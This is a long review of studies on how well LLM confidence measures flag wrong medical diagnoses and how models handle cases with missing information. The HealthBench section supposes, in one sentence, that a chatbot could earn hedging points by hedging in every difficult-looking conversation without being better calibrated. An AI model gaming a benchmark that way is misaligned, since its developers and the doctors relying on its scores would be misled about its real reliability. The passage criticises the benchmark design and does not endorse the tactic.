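Researchers compared stated confidence, token probability and sample consistency on open-ended medical cases. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 723 cases: 418 licensing-exam questions without the answer options, 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 105 scenarios based on difficult hospital patients. The models had to give a diagnosis in some cases and a treatment in others, and doctors graded the answers. To measure sample consistency, the researchers had each model answer every question 15 times. Testoni and Calixto (2026) later extended this experiment in *Mind the Gap*.

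Sample consistency separated right answers from wrong ones best in six of the eight combinations of model and task. For diagnosis, its best AUROC was 0.77 for GPT-3.5, 0.79 for GPT-4, 0.77 for Llama 2 and 0.68 for Llama 3. It performed worse on treatment for every model except Llama 3, with values between 0.56 and 0.75. On diagnosis, token probability reached an AUROC of 0.70 only with GPT-3.5, and stated confidence reached it only with GPT-4. Stated confidence was consistently too high.

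The team measured agreement in two ways. In one, GPT-4 read the 15 answers and counted how many matched the most common one. In the other, a small network turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and software computed how similar the lists were. The similarity scores discriminated slightly better (0.68–0.79, against 0.66–0.74 for the counts), but the counts were much better calibrated. Nearly all the similarity scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0, probably because any two answers about the same patient have a lot in common, so a score of 0.85 could accompany serious disagreement. A hospital with reference cases could use them to recalibrate the similarity scores, but one without them would do better to use the counts.

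Bentegeac and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about token probability. They gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and asked for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Every model tended to state a confidence above 80, whether or not it was right. The token probability of the letter discriminated better than stated confidence for all nine. Here are four of them:

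| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability | Right when token probability was above the cut-off | Right when it was below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |

GPT-4o answered 89% of the 2,522 questions correctly and got about 280 wrong. By the paper's figures, a doctor who checked only the answers below the confidence cut-off would have reviewed roughly 700 answers and found about 240 of the errors. This result is very useful but slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose each cut-off on the same questions they used to test it.

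The cut-off for GPT-4o was 100% after rounding, so an answer with a token probability of 99% fell in the group that was right only two times in three. Readers would not guess that from the number, so a hospital would have to relabel token probabilities before showing them to anyone, just as it would relabel stated percentages.

The two experiments probably gave different results because their answers took different forms. On the exam, the whole answer was a single token, a letter that can be written only one way. The models also gave that letter immediately, without first writing out reasoning that could have settled the answer. An open-ended diagnosis can be worded in many ways, so its token probabilities reflect uncertainty about the wording as well as the disease. Diagnosing real patients doesn't involve choosing from lettered options, so the open-ended result is the better guide to practice.

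A test in obstetrics and gynaecology supports this explanation. Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, turned 1,670 questions from a British specialist exam into short-answer questions and put each to GPT-4o ten times. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. Measures based on token probabilities therefore worked very well on answer letters but poorly on written answers, with much the same model. The exams and the exact measures differed too, so the form of the answer may not explain the whole gap.

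When specialists judged the answers to 105 of the questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose to 0.97. If those questions were typical, many of the apparent failures in the full set came from mistakes in the automatic marking. But 105 questions is a small sample, and a result so close to perfect needs to be replicated elsewhere. The grouping step fully succeeded on only 30% of the questions, although the scores were still informative when the grouping was incomplete.

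Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar advantage outside medicine. Over 30 combinations of older models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that did not account for meaning. In one medical example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right mutation of the protein and sometimes a neighbouring one, even though only the random sampling differed. They call such arbitrary errors "confabulations", and repeated sampling is well suited to finding them.

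### Why the next word's probability is not the patient's risk

The numbers used so far to judge whether a model's answer is right might also estimate the chance that a patient has a disease. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested this on the records of 660 patients at an American hospital. Doctors had reviewed the charts to establish which patients had sepsis (43%), an abnormal heart rhythm (16%) or heart failure (11%).

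The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and blood results into text and asked two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, whether the patient had the disease, with "A. Yes" and "B. No" as the possible answers. They converted each model's raw scores for the two letters into a probability of "yes". They also asked each model to state the probability as a percentage. For comparison, they trained a conventional statistical classifier on the same records.

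Neither number from the language models was useful. The AUROC, which measures how well a number separates patients with the disease from those without it, averaged 0.50 for the letters and 0.51 for the stated percentages. The probability of "yes" was always between 32.3% and 33.7%, so the sickest and healthiest patients got nearly the same figure. The conventional classifier did better on all three diseases.

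The calibration errors from this test show how misleading such a number can be. For Mistral's letters, the error was 0.07 for sepsis, 0.18 for abnormal rhythms and 0.21 for heart failure. Each error is close to the gap between a constant 33% and the share of patients with that disease. Mistral looked fairly well calibrated on sepsis because the share of patients in this group with sepsis happened to be close to 33%.

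Part of the explanation is that conditions can appear at different frequencies in the training text than among patients, as in the phaeochromocytoma example. But even a perfect corpus would not solve the problem, because the probability of a word in an answer is not an estimate of risk. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients with certain findings have sepsis. For each of the 100, the best answer to "Does this patient have sepsis?" is "No", although a yes-or-no answer can't express the 20% risk. A model that has learned to give the best answer will put almost all its probability on "No", perhaps 99%, leaving 1% on "Yes", far below the actual risk. Repeated sampling doesn't help, because this model will answer "No" almost every time.

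The models' hidden states contained information about the patients that the probabilities of "A" and "B" did not reflect. When Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on those internal numbers, it performed almost as well as the conventional classifier for sepsis. But this training required patients with known diagnoses, and a hospital that has such records could train a conventional classifier directly.

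Testoni and Calixto fairly object that this study used a few outdated models. The failure of the stated percentages may well not apply to current models, since o1-preview estimated disease probabilities quite well on five primary-care cases. But the argument about the word "No" does not depend on the model's age. A doctor who wants a pre-test probability should ask the model for one and check it against records, rather than infer it from the probability of a word.

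### Results from newer models

Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties. The models wrote out their answers and then picked one of four options, and the researchers shuffled the options each time so that a preference for a particular letter would not look like consistency. For each question, they computed semantic entropy over the options chosen in ten answers.

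It gave the best overall combination of calibration and discrimination. For the two reasoning models and the six commoner specialties, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Answers needed | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1 70B | AUROC, s1.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Signs of hesitation in the working | 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
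| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Testoni and Calixto's new hesitation measure uses the fact that reasoning models often write "Wait…" or ask themselves questions as they reason. They fitted a formula that predicts whether an answer is right from the number of these hesitations and the length of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the formula achieved much of the advantage of semantic entropy with a tenth of the sampling, and its calibration error was lower in both models. But fitting the formula requires questions with known answers, and it doesn't transfer from one model to another. More uses of "Wait" were associated with wrong answers in DeepSeek-R1 but with right ones in s1.1. The measure also requires the full text of the reasoning, which several commercial developers hide.

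Discrimination varied widely between specialties. For GPT-4.1, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology but about 0.75 in gastroenterology, neurology and infectious diseases, although the model's accuracy was 88–90% in all four. In speech and language pathology, where the model's accuracy was only 31%, the AUROC was 0.50. A neurologist therefore couldn't judge how well semantic entropy works in neurology from an average over all of medicine.

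A confidence measure can also work well on an inaccurate model. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, had the best discrimination, even though it answered only about half the obstetrics questions correctly. Agreement among its repeated answers was a good sign that it was right, but a doctor would still prefer the larger model's answers.

The most recent systems appear in a study of ultrasound cases. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases with images and asked each model for an answer and a percentage 20 times per case. They also devised a hybrid score, which multiplies an option's share of the answers by the average confidence stated with it:

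hybrid score = (times chosen / n) × (average stated confidence when chosen)

The option with the highest score becomes the answer. If the seven embolism answers in the earlier example had an average stated confidence of 85%, the hybrid score would be 0.7 × 85%, or about 60%.

| Model | Stated confidence, first answer | Share of the most common answer | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
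| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

These figures are AUROCs, and with 94 cases each is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. So repeated answers were clearly better for Gemini, but for GPT-5 and Claude a single stated percentage did about as well as 20 repeats. The hybrid score looks promising, but the researchers developed it on these same cases and say it needs testing on others.

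The hybrid score also improved calibration. For GPT-5, its calibration error was 0.098, against 0.176 for the first stated percentage and 0.206 for the share of the most common answer. Some of this improvement is arithmetic, because the score multiplies the share by another fraction and so can never be higher than the share alone. Almost any method that lowers confidence scores will improve calibration in an overconfident model, but lowering them could worsen it in an underconfident one.

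Repeating a question takes a lot of time and tokens with reasoning models. GPT-5 took 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens to answer one ultrasound case once. Ten answers took nearly 16 minutes, and 20 took 29 minutes and about 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o took two minutes to answer 20 times. A hospital could send the requests at the same time and wait only for the slowest reply, but it would still pay for every token. The results stabilised after about ten repeats, so the last ten added little.

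### When the model repeats its mistake

Suppose the man with chest pain has a torn aorta, but the model answers "pulmonary embolism" all ten times. The consistency is 100%, the semantic entropy is zero and the token probability is probably close to 1. All three measures indicate high confidence in the wrong diagnosis, and another hundred samples would only make it look more reliable.

Errors like this are common enough to matter. In the exam results from Bentegeac and colleagues, 13% of GPT-4o's wrong answers had a token probability above the cut-off, so the cut-off would have missed about 36 mistakes. In the ultrasound study, taking the most common of 20 answers did not improve Gemini's accuracy, which fell from 74% to 72%. Han and colleagues suggest that Gemini tended to repeat the same errors across answers. If the errors had been random, taking the most common answer would have corrected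 many of them.

Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not address consistent errors. It finds answers that change from one random sample to the next, but a model that has absorbed a widespread misconception, or that reasons wrongly in the same way each time, keeps giving the same wrong answer. Consistent errors may become a larger share of all errors as models improve, if better training removes the inconsistent answers first, but none of these studies followed one line of models for long enough to show that.

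### Comparing one model with others

One response is to ask different models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a target model's answers both with each other and with the answers of a few other models. The function s(a, b) measures how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. Their scores are

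self-disagreement = 1 − average of s over pairs of the target's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average of s over pairs of one target answer and one answer from another model

cross-model term = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

Suppose the similarity s is 1 when two answers name the same disease and 0 when they name different ones. If the target model names an embolism every time, its self-disagreement is 0. If one other model also names an embolism every time, while two others always name a torn aorta, the target model's average similarity to the other models is 1/3 and the total uncertainty is 0.67. All of that uncertainty comes from the cross-model term, so repeatedly sampling the target model alone would have missed it.

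The paper labels self-disagreement "aleatoric" and the cross-model term "epistemic". The label "aleatoric" could mislead a doctor, because a model's answers can vary when it never learned a fact, which has nothing to do with chance in the patient.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and school maths. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. On average, total uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than self-disagreement did in every task, and the AUROC rose by as much as 0.15. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, where repeated sampling fails, the wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model terms than the right ones.

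On a set of hard factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not much better than chance.

The choice of the other models matters because slightly altered copies of the target would share its mistakes. In MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says the team tried more complex arrangements, but using models from different companies worked best. Even these models may share training data, and then the method underestimates the uncertainty. They could all agree on a wrong answer, like the ten networks in the phaeochromocytoma example.

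Models can also disagree when one of them is right. The cross-model term worked best on tasks where the models mostly got the same questions right, and worst where each was good at different ones. This is a problem for rare diseases, because if one strong model recognises a disease that the others have never learned, their disagreement counts against the right answer. The term was also a poor guide on summarisation, where many different answers are acceptable. Similarly, Tomov and colleagues found that disagreement among three models became little better than chance as a guide on ambiguous trivia questions, which have several valid answers.

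None of the ten tasks was clinical, so the gain in diagnosis is unknown. The method should work better when the model is asked for the single most likely disease than for a list of possibilities, since two good lists can differ. It also requires sending the patient's details to several companies, unless the hospital runs open models itself. The researchers who compared the three measures on open-ended cases left out combinations of models because they judged them too expensive under the privacy rules for medical data.

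### Turning the score into a sentence

A semantic entropy of 1.16 bits means nothing to most doctors, and "70%" from seven matching answers in ten invites them to read it as the chance of an embolism. The hospital can avoid both problems by recalibrating on past cases, as it would for stated percentages, but sorting them by how many of ten answers match. Here is an invented example with 500 cases:

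| Matching answers out of 10 | Past cases | Leading diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 | 229 (88%) |
| 8 or 9 | 110 | 77 (70%) |
| 5 to 7 | 90 | 47 (52%) |
| Fewer than 5 | 40 | 12 (30%) |

For the man with chest pain, the software could then print: "The model's diagnosis was pulmonary embolism in 7 of 10 answers, a heart attack in 2 and a torn aorta in 1. When 5 to 7 answers matched in past cases here, the leading diagnosis was right about half the time."

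The counts show how often the model repeated a diagnosis, while the past cases show how often such diagnoses were correct. Reporting the two separately keeps readers from mistaking agreement for accuracy. The software should also show a message for cases in the top row, because unanimous answers account for 31 of the 135 errors in the table: "The model gave the same diagnosis in all 10 answers. In past cases like this, about one in eight was wrong." If the hospital also consults other models, the software could add that two of the three named a torn aorta, although the hospital would need further past cases to say how often such a warning is justified.

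Testoni and Calixto measured uncertainty but didn't study how to communicate it to users, so we can't tell from their results whether doctors would act sensibly on these sentences. The minority answers still have an obvious use. A doctor who reads "right about half the time" has reason to keep looking, and if she also reads "a torn aorta in 1", she has reason to choose a scan that shows the aorta as well as the lungs.

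## Cases with too little information to diagnose

Every way of estimating confidence starts from the findings given to the model. Suppose the doctor describes the man's chest pain but leaves out his pulse, oxygen level and blood test. A pulmonary embolism fits this description, but so do many other conditions, and a cardiologist on the phone would ask for more information before diagnosing him. An LLM could also ask, decline to give a diagnosis, which researchers call abstention, or give one with low stated confidence. The worst reply is a confident diagnosis, because it gives the doctor no reason to provide the missing findings.

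### Why exam questions hide the problem

Exam writers start from the answer, always list it among the options, and include the findings a good student needs to reach it. Exams therefore don't penalize a model that never checks whether it has enough information.

A model that always states 90% confidence is well calibrated on any exam where it gets 90% of the questions right. If someone deletes the decisive finding from each question, its accuracy might fall to 60% while it still states 90%. Results on the original exam don't show whether a model would lower its confidence when that finding is missing.

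*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 13.6% of consultations at American primary-care clinics lacked some clinical information. Models seem to be weakest early in a case, when least is known. In the Mass General Brigham study, the 21 models tested usually named the right final diagnosis but rarely produced an adequate list of candidates. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* reports the team's conclusion that these models still reason poorly at the initial diagnosis.

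### Taking away the right answer

MetaMedQA tests models on 1,373 medical questions, some of which are impossible to answer correctly because the right answer is missing from the options or no answer is known. Griot and colleagues (2025) concluded from the results, published in *Nature Communications*, that LLMs lack the metacognition (roughly, the ability to judge their own knowledge) that reliable medical reasoning requires.

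*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 nano recognised 19.1% of the missing answers and 25.9% of the unanswerable questions, while GPT-5.5 recognised 67.8% and 56.2%. GPT-5.5's stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.58 for GPT-4.1 nano. The earlier conclusion therefore looks too broad for newer models, but GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise about a third of the missing answers, and its average confidence was high even when it was wrong.

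*When Confidence Fails* looked more closely at what models do when they don't abstain. The researchers took 500 four-option questions from MedMCQA and asked five models for an answer and a confidence. Then they replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", in a random position, and asked again. Every other choice was now wrong. The last column of this table follows from the paper's error rates:

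| Model | Right on intact questions | Mean confidence, intact | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean confidence, right option removed | Wrong answers stated below 80%, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | over 99% | under 1% |

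GPT-5 abstained about half as often as GPT-4o, which makes it less safe by that measure. It gave a wrong answer to 404 of the 500 altered questions, compared with 309 for GPT-4o. But only 93 of GPT-5's wrong answers came with a confidence of 80% or more, compared with 214 of GPT-4o's. If a hospital had a doctor check every answer with a confidence below 80%, GPT-5 would leave fewer than half as many errors unchecked, though choosing such a cut-off is a problem in itself.

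Failing to give a warning is therefore a worse fault than failing to abstain. A doctor who reads "pulmonary embolism, 55%" has a guess, and the low percentage is a reason to look further. Token probability would not have given this warning for GPT-4o, since it averaged 88.3% on the altered questions. OpenAI did not release token probabilities for GPT-5.

The 80% cut-off makes GPT-5 look better than it should in one respect. The cut-off is almost exactly the model's mean confidence on intact questions, so it would probably also flag many correct answers for checking. The paper doesn't report how many, so it is unclear how much checking the cut-off would require.

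It's also unclear what a percentage means when the answer is "insufficient information". One model might write 90% because it is sure that the question can't be answered, and another might write 10% because it has no diagnosis. GPT-5 apparently gave low percentages for some of its abstentions. Its calibration error on the altered questions was 60 points, although its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 50. These figures can differ only if accuracy was higher than confidence in some of the bins, and the only right answers were abstentions. So part of the fall in GPT-5's mean confidence may come from its abstentions rather than its wrong diagnoses. The MetaMedQA reanalysis avoided some of this ambiguity by asking separately for a confidence and for whether more information was needed.

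A more basic objection is that the altered questions still include all the findings about the patient and omit only the right answer from the list of options. A model that worked out the right answer but couldn't find it on the list would be correct to reject the statement that the information is insufficient, and might then pick the closest remaining option. The experiment shows how models behave when every diagnosis offered is wrong, which does happen to doctors, but it's only indirect evidence about cases with missing findings.

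### Warning the model that details may be missing

The same researchers also added a caution to the prompt without changing the options. The mildest version noted that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest said that the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain.

The warnings had little effect. GPT-5's mean confidence fell from 80.9% without a warning to 79.8% with the strongest one, and GPT-4o's fell from 90.9% to 89.5%. *When Confidence Fails* interprets this as the models' inability to take in signals of uncertainty.

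That doesn't follow, because the warnings were false. The questions still contained everything needed to answer them, and accuracy barely changed (GPT-5's rose from 82.8% to 83.6%). If GPT-5 had lowered its confidence to 60% because of the warning, it would have been badly underconfident. A doctor would want a model to base its confidence on the findings and ignore a general remark that something may be missing. GPT-4o's overconfidence is a real fault, but the warnings didn't reveal it, since its confidence was too high with or without them.

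### Taking away a fact about the patient

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed a key fact from each of 1,007 MedQA questions, which come from medical licensing exams, and 1,000 questions from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. GPT-4.1 mini listed the key facts in each question, chose the one whose removal would do most to prevent a correct answer, and rewrote the question without it. The correct answer remained among the options. Each question had versions with and without an extra option to abstain.

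This is closer to the doctor's situation. Annotators checked 49 of the shortened questions and judged that a clinician would defer, ask for more information or order tests in 38 of them. The models they checked, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, abstained in only 5 of those 38 and in 2 of the other 11. With so few cases, the true rate at which these models abstain when they should could be from about 6% to 27%, but even 27% would be poor.

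The full results show a further problem. These are four of the models on MedQA, answering without written reasoning or worked examples:

| Model | Right on intact questions, no abstention option | Right on intact questions, with the option | Abstained, intact questions | Abstained, key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 69% | 67% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53% | 50% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
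| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 55% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 38% | 38% | 49% |

Qwen2.5 7B abstained most often, but it abstained almost as often on questions with nothing missing, and having the option lowered its accuracy on those questions by 16 points. Abstentions, like confidence percentages, need to discriminate between cases. If a model abstains on 38% of complete cases and 49% of incomplete ones, a doctor can learn very little from an abstention about whether her case is complete.

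Written reasoning and worked examples hardly changed how often the models abstained, but the wording of the prompt may have. The prompt included a statement that only one option was correct, followed by "Please make your best effort and select the correct answer". A model that follows instructions closely could easily treat this as an instruction not to abstain. The paper also lists an abstention rate of exactly zero for every GPT model, even in the versions with no abstention option, where the other models' entries are blank. The GPT rates may therefore never have been measured.

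The GPT models' token probabilities are more informative. The team used them for conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of plausible answers instead of one. The software uses 30% of the questions to find the probability threshold that the right option exceeds 90% of the time. For each remaining question, it keeps every option above that threshold, and a larger set indicates more uncertainty.

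On intact MedQA questions, GPT-4.1's sets contained 1.94 options on average. Removing the key fact raised the average to 2.65, so the model's probabilities did respond to the missing evidence, even though its choice of answer never did. Adding the abstention option to an intact question raised the average only to 2.05, and an extra option tends to enlarge the sets anyway because there is one more thing to include. Machcha and colleagues conclude that across their models the abstention option mattered much more than the missing fact, but the opposite was true for GPT-4.1.

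The model's accuracy fell from 82% to 69% when the key fact was missing. That is still well above chance, so abstaining on every shortened question would have withheld many correct answers. Some of the 69% may come from exam questions the model memorized in training, which wouldn't help with a new patient. But doctors with incomplete information usually name a working diagnosis and order the test that could overturn it. A model that gives its best guess with suitably lower confidence, and names the missing result, is more useful to them than one that abstains.

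### Information that arrives in stages

In a real consultation, the doctor starts with almost no information and gradually learns more. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this by showing a model each case in steps. The 583 cases came from three sources: invented patients, doctor–patient dialogues, and licensing-exam questions without the answer options. The model first saw a single exchange or sentence, then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and finally all of the case. At each step it gave a diagnosis, and the team calculated the model's confidence in that diagnosis by up to 27 methods.

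Accuracy rose roughly linearly as the information came in, and GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose with it. Across the six steps, the correlation between average confidence and average accuracy was 0.98 or 0.99 in each of the three sets of cases.

This correlation is less reassuring than it sounds because it measures only whether confidence and accuracy rise together, whatever their levels. If a model's accuracy rose from 10% to 60% in steps of 10 points while its confidence rose from 90% to 95% in steps of 1, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although the model would be far too confident throughout. The correlation also uses averages over many patients, while a doctor is diagnosing one. GPT-4.1's stated confidence was weak at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 on the invented patients and 0.63 on the dialogues.

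Sample consistency, the share of a model's repeated answers that agree, was much worse at tracking incoming information. For GPT-4.1, its correlation with accuracy was only 0.11 on the invented patients and 0.36 on the dialogues, though it reached 0.83 on the exam cases. Ren and colleagues explain this with the example of a patient who has so far mentioned only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model that has learned that flu is common may answer "flu" every time. Its answers then agree completely because it has one default guess.

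This is an important limit on the good results for repeated answers in the previous section, most of which came from complete cases.

Averaged token probabilities have a different weakness here, because in a long medical name they can hide one uncertain token among several nearly certain ones. When the open model Llama 3.1 wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", it gave a low probability to the first token, "Ant". The remaining tokens were nearly certain given that start, so the average was still 0.754.

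### Checking what is missing

Ren and colleagues' own method, MedConf, checks directly for missing information. The model names a diagnosis, and software retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical articles, textbooks and Wikipedia. From these, the model lists the expected symptoms and marks how important each one is. It then labels each symptom as supported or contradicted by what the patient has said, or as missing, and uses the labels to give a confidence from 0 to 100.

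In the paper's example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. The fever supports this diagnosis, but several decisive symptoms are missing, so the confidence is 30.

Across two models and three sets of cases, MedConf's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, which was 0.02 to 0.11 above the best other method each time. Its confidence was also steadier when the team appended a reworded copy of one or two exchanges, which added no new information. For the same patient, it varied by an average of 12% of its mean, compared with 48% for Llama 3.1's plain stated confidence. The model still writes the final number itself, so MedConf needs recalibration like any other way of asking for a percentage.

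The list of missing symptoms may be more useful to the doctor than the score. A score of 30% could mean that the patient's findings conflict or that nobody has asked about some symptoms, and a few questions will help only in the second case. The list is a practical way to find uncertainty that more evidence can reduce.

The team also tried letting confidence decide when to stop asking. A simulated doctor questioned a simulated patient until its confidence passed a threshold, and then gave a diagnosis:

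| Source of the confidence score | Average length of the consultation | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 utterances | 24% |
| Agreement of repeated answers | 18.0 utterances | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 utterances | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 utterances | 36% |

The system that used token probabilities became confident almost at once and stopped asking questions too early. MedConf reached the same accuracy as plain stated confidence with about seven fewer utterances. These results depend heavily on the confidence thresholds. A higher threshold would have made the token-probability system ask more questions, so a fair comparison would try several thresholds for each method. A 36% success rate is also low, which suggests that these systems needed to do more than ask questions for longer.

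### Whether chatbots ask without being told to

HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, tests whether a chatbot asks for more information without being built specifically to do so. Two of its seven themes concern missing information. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes "context-seeking" as detecting that important clinical details are missing and asking for them, and "responding under uncertainty" as hedging when the case is ambiguous or the medical evidence is weak.

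Doctors wrote the 48,562 grading rules in HealthBench, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes it. Most of the conversations are synthetic. On a subset of 1,000 hard ones, the models that were leading when the subset was selected scored below 32%.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, performs about as well as the company's frontier models on an aggregate of health tests. It says good performance includes recognising when more context is needed and explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence. Recent progress on these two skills is hard to judge from an aggregate, because it also covers accuracy, clarity and completeness and can rise even if the model asks no more questions than before.

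HealthBench also doesn't measure calibration. A grader can check that a reply asks about the patient's medication, or that it hedges where doctors thought it should, but these checks don't show how often the hedged diagnoses are right. A chatbot could earn the points for hedging by hedging in every conversation that looks difficult, without being any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

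### Training a model on incomplete notes

Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained models, which they call ConfiDx, to notice missing evidence. Their four tasks are to name the disease, explain which findings support it, recognise whether there is too little evidence for a confident diagnosis, and explain what is missing.

To label the training data, the team used the official diagnostic criteria for each disease to decide whether a note had too little information. They treated the evidence as complete if the note met the criteria, and the diagnosis as uncertain otherwise. In one case, a note suggested acute liver failure but did not meet the requirement that the patient had no earlier cirrhosis. The patient might instead have had a sudden worsening of cirrhosis, which needs different treatment.

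The notes came from a Boston hospital and covered twelve diseases of the heart, liver and hormonal system. The team removed the diagnosis from each note. LLM agents then marked the passages that satisfied each diagnostic criterion, and the team made incomplete notes by masking some of those passages. Medical experts checked that the masking had not changed the underlying diagnosis. About half of the 24,367 notes were complete and half incomplete. The team used about 17,000 of them to fine-tune four open models with 70 billion parameters each.

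Before this training, the best of the four models recognised only 5.7% of the incomplete notes in the test set. Afterwards, they recognised between 59% and 66%. They averaged 47% on diseases absent from the training data and 50% on notes from a hospital in Minnesota. So the models learned something general about comparing a note with criteria, though a good part of the skill was specific to the diseases and hospital in their training data.

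Identifying what was missing was much harder, and the trained models correctly identified only 21% to 25% of the missing evidence, up from about 2%. This is a serious limitation because the doctor needs to know which test to order. Diagnostic accuracy also remained poor. It was about 20% before training and rose by at least two thirds, but some models still got most diagnoses wrong.

False alarms would also be a problem in ordinary use. The paper reports the share of incomplete notes that the models caught, and a score that combines this share with the proportion of alarms that were justified. If the best figures for both belong to the same model, it caught 66% of incomplete notes and wrongly flagged about 20% of complete ones. In the test set, where half the notes were incomplete, about three in four alarms were justified. But if only 13.6% of notes are incomplete, as in the primary-care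 survey, the model would flag 9 incomplete notes and 17 complete ones in every 100, so about two in three alarms would be false.

Zhou and colleagues also compared ConfiDx with larger commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 published case reports. They gave every commercial model the correct diagnosis and its criteria, and asked only whether the evidence was sufficient for that diagnosis. The five commercial models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, were right 52% of the time on average, while the ConfiDx models were right at least 80% of the time. Twenty reports are too few to rank the models, and later models may do better. But the result suggests that giving a model the criteria isn't enough for it to judge reliably whether the evidence is sufficient.

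The criteria are only a proxy for real uncertainty. A note can satisfy every item in a guideline even though the patient has another disease, and an experienced doctor can be justifiably sure of a diagnosis before every item is documented. ConfiDx estimates whether the note is complete, which doesn't establish how often diagnoses based on complete notes are correct.

### What ConfiDx added to the experts' judgement

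In a final experiment, medical experts and ConfiDx worked on 200 notes about diseases that the model had not been trained on. The experts first made their own diagnosis for each note. The model then received the note and their diagnosis, and the experts took its output into account.

The experts working alone beat ConfiDx on all four tasks. With its help, a group from hepatology and emergency medicine improved by 10.7% at recognising uncertainty and by 26% at explaining it. Their explanations of the diagnosis improved by 14.6%, but their diagnostic accuracy hardly changed. They also looked at each case a second time, which may account for part of the gains.

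The experts' diagnosis was evidently a great help to the model. By itself, ConfiDx was right on fewer than 30% of notes about unfamiliar diseases. When it had the experts' diagnosis, it agreed with them in 158 of the 200 cases:

| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ConfiDx agreed | 148 | 10 |
| ConfiDx disagreed | 14 | 28 |

Zhou and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the model did not merely copy the experts. The figures also show that disagreement was a strong warning that the experts were wrong. They were wrong in 67% of the cases where ConfiDx disagreed with them and 6% of those where it agreed, compared with 19% overall. If the experts had reviewed only the 42 disputed cases, they would have rechecked 28 of their 38 errors.

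The experts' accuracy still stayed about the same. The model may have rejected their wrong diagnoses without offering the right ones, or the experts may have kept their first opinion. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing the reverse order, in which ConfiDx proposes a diagnosis and the clinician reviews it. With unfamiliar diseases, that first diagnosis would be wrong about seven times in ten.

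## How training makes models overconfident and how it can correct them

ConfiDx got better at flagging incomplete notes because its developers trained it on thousands of labelled examples. Most LLMs get no such training, and the usual way they are developed encourages overconfidence. People who rate a model's replies tend to reject hedged ones, and most tests developers use give no credit for "I don't know".

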